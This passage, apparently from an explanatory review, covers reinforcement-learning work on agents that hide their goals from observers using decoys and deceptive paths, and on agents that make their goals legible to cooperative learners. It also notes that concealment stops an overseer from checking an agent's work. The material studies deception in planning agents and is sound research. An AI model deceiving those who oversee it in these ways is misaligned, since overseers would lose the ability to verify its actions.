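| 0 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 4 |

With one real machine, a random guess would succeed 20 times in 100, so at β = 0.9 the intruder did about twice as well as chance. A likely reason is that this method pushes behaviour away from the optimum without controlling where it ends up. The best solution always lies at the edge of the possible policies, so a small change in β can move it to a quite different policy, which may make the real machine conspicuous again. A defender therefore can't assume that more deception is safer, and has to test each setting against the attacks it expects.

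### Why decoys are cheap

The 98 per cent depends heavily on the decoys. A real machine earns 10 per step, minus any penalties, and the penalty for defending itself is 5. Kim and colleagues set all of a decoy's rewards and penalties at 1 per cent of these, so a decoy loses only 0.05 by defending itself. The real machine can therefore behave almost as before, while most of the deceptive behaviour comes from the decoys.

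In general, the reward an agent loses through deception is the time it spends deceiving multiplied by the reward lost per step. In the ten rooms, the agent that divided its choices evenly spent 4.5 units of discounted time in a decoy worth 0, and lost 4.5 in reward. If the decoy were worth 0.9, it would lose only 0.45. But an observer who then went to the decoy would find something almost as valuable as the real target, so the decoy would be poor protection if the target were a herd of animals.

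A ranger service with a single patrol has no decoys that can act misleadingly at 1 per cent of the loss. While its patrol is in an empty valley, nobody watches the animals. The simulation also leaves out the cost of buying and running the decoys, so the 98 per cent figure applies to a defender who already has them.

### Observers who learn from experience

Kim and colleagues leave it to later work to study adversaries who expect deception and react to it. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that improves with practice. An agent crosses a grid to one of five possible goals and tries to hide which one, as the driver of a cash truck might. The observer sees about the first half of the route and guesses the goal. After each trip, it learns the full route and the true goal, and updates its neural network.

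Earlier deceptive methods worked well at first because the observer had trained only on shortest routes. Over 400 trips, it learned to recognise their detours and began to identify the goal early in the journey. An agent that adjusted its route after every trip also fell behind, because the observer had always improved by the time the agent responded. The proposed method also adjusts the agent's starting policy every two trips, to anticipate how the observer will learn. Its goal remained the hardest to identify throughout, though its routes were slightly longer. When pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the agent, they caught it more often as the observer gained experience, whichever method the agent used, but the rate rose most slowly with the proposed method.

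This test makes deception easier for the agent because, after each trip, it learns how likely the observer thought each goal was. It uses this to plan the next deception. A truck company doesn't normally learn how likely robbers thought each destination was.

A lasting reward is even harder to hide than the destination of a single trip. Chirra and colleagues remark that an observer who sees many journeys end in the same place can easily find the goal, however winding the routes. To hide a lasting reward, an agent has to keep spending time elsewhere, so it collects less reward for as long as it keeps the secret.

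### Giving up return to be understood

A person teaching a willing apprentice has the opposite aim, and may give up some return to make the reward easier to infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

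An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this responds to two staples by making 90 more, and to one of each by making 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49:

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 | 51 |

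The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's work. Making one of each brings a total of 51 whatever θ is, while making two paperclips brings 2θ + 90θ = 92θ. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best demonstration, even for an apprentice that expects an expert.

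If all values of θ are equally likely, teaching in this example adds only about 0.27 to an expected total of 69, because most people's preferences are strong enough that the expert's choice conveys them.

Teaching matters more when the best behaviour shows only a small part of the reward. In a simulation on a grid with two valuable areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstration visited both. Over 500 random rewards, robots that watched instructive demonstrations inferred the reward more accurately than those that watched the expert, and lost less return when they acted alone. They learned best when they assumed the person made a moderate number of mistakes. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, and if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, it cannot distinguish the many rewards that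 share the same best path.

To plan these demonstrations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues maximise

return − η ‖μ_θ − μ‖²

where μ contains the feature totals of the demonstration and μ_θ the totals that the robot would expect from someone with the true reward. Kim and colleagues' targeted deception has almost the same formula. It also subtracts a squared distance from a target pattern of behaviour, but its target comes from a false goal. The same calculation can therefore teach or deceive, depending on the target.

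In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used a faster algorithm to solve larger versions of the game and found the same pattern. The person taught, the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching, and the person's reward increased. Teaching requires both sides to understand what is happening. In the corridor where the middle room is worth 0.5, a teacher could step back into that room once to show that it has some value, giving up less than 0.5 in reward, but a robot that expected perfect behaviour could not explain the step.

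### Friends and enemies with the same view

A demonstration that teaches an apprentice also teaches any spy who sees it, so an agent that acts differently to mislead the spy misleads the apprentice too. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats hiding a goal and making it legible as exact opposites. The agent hides its goal by choosing a plan that looks consistent with at least k different goals, and makes it legible by choosing actions that help the observer rule goals out.

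*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) examines when an agent can make its goal clear to a friend while hiding it from an enemy. In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, two of them at factory A and two at factory B. Its friend can read barcodes that identify the factory but not the package, and its enemy can't tell any of the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from A, the friend knows exactly which two it has, while the enemy is left with six possible pairs. If it loads one from each factory, the friend can only narrow the load down to four possible pairs.

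An agent can inform a friend and mislead an enemy through its behaviour only if the friend can see something the enemy can't and the agent knows what each of them can see. Even then, it may have to be less clear to the friend to confuse the enemy.

Concealment therefore has a drawback that the lost return doesn't measure. Other drivers need some idea of where a car is going, and a charity that pays for ranger patrols needs to know that the patrols protect the animals. The rangers could tell the charity their reward function in private, but the charity could no longer check it against the patrol records, because a patrol that visits an empty valley to fool poachers looks just like one neglecting its work.

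The rangers can restore that check by also giving the charity their method of deception, its settings and any random choices involved. The charity can then calculate which patrols the stated reward should have produced and compare them with the records. But poachers who obtained the same information could work backwards from the patrols to the animals, so the charity would have to guard that information as carefully as the reward function.
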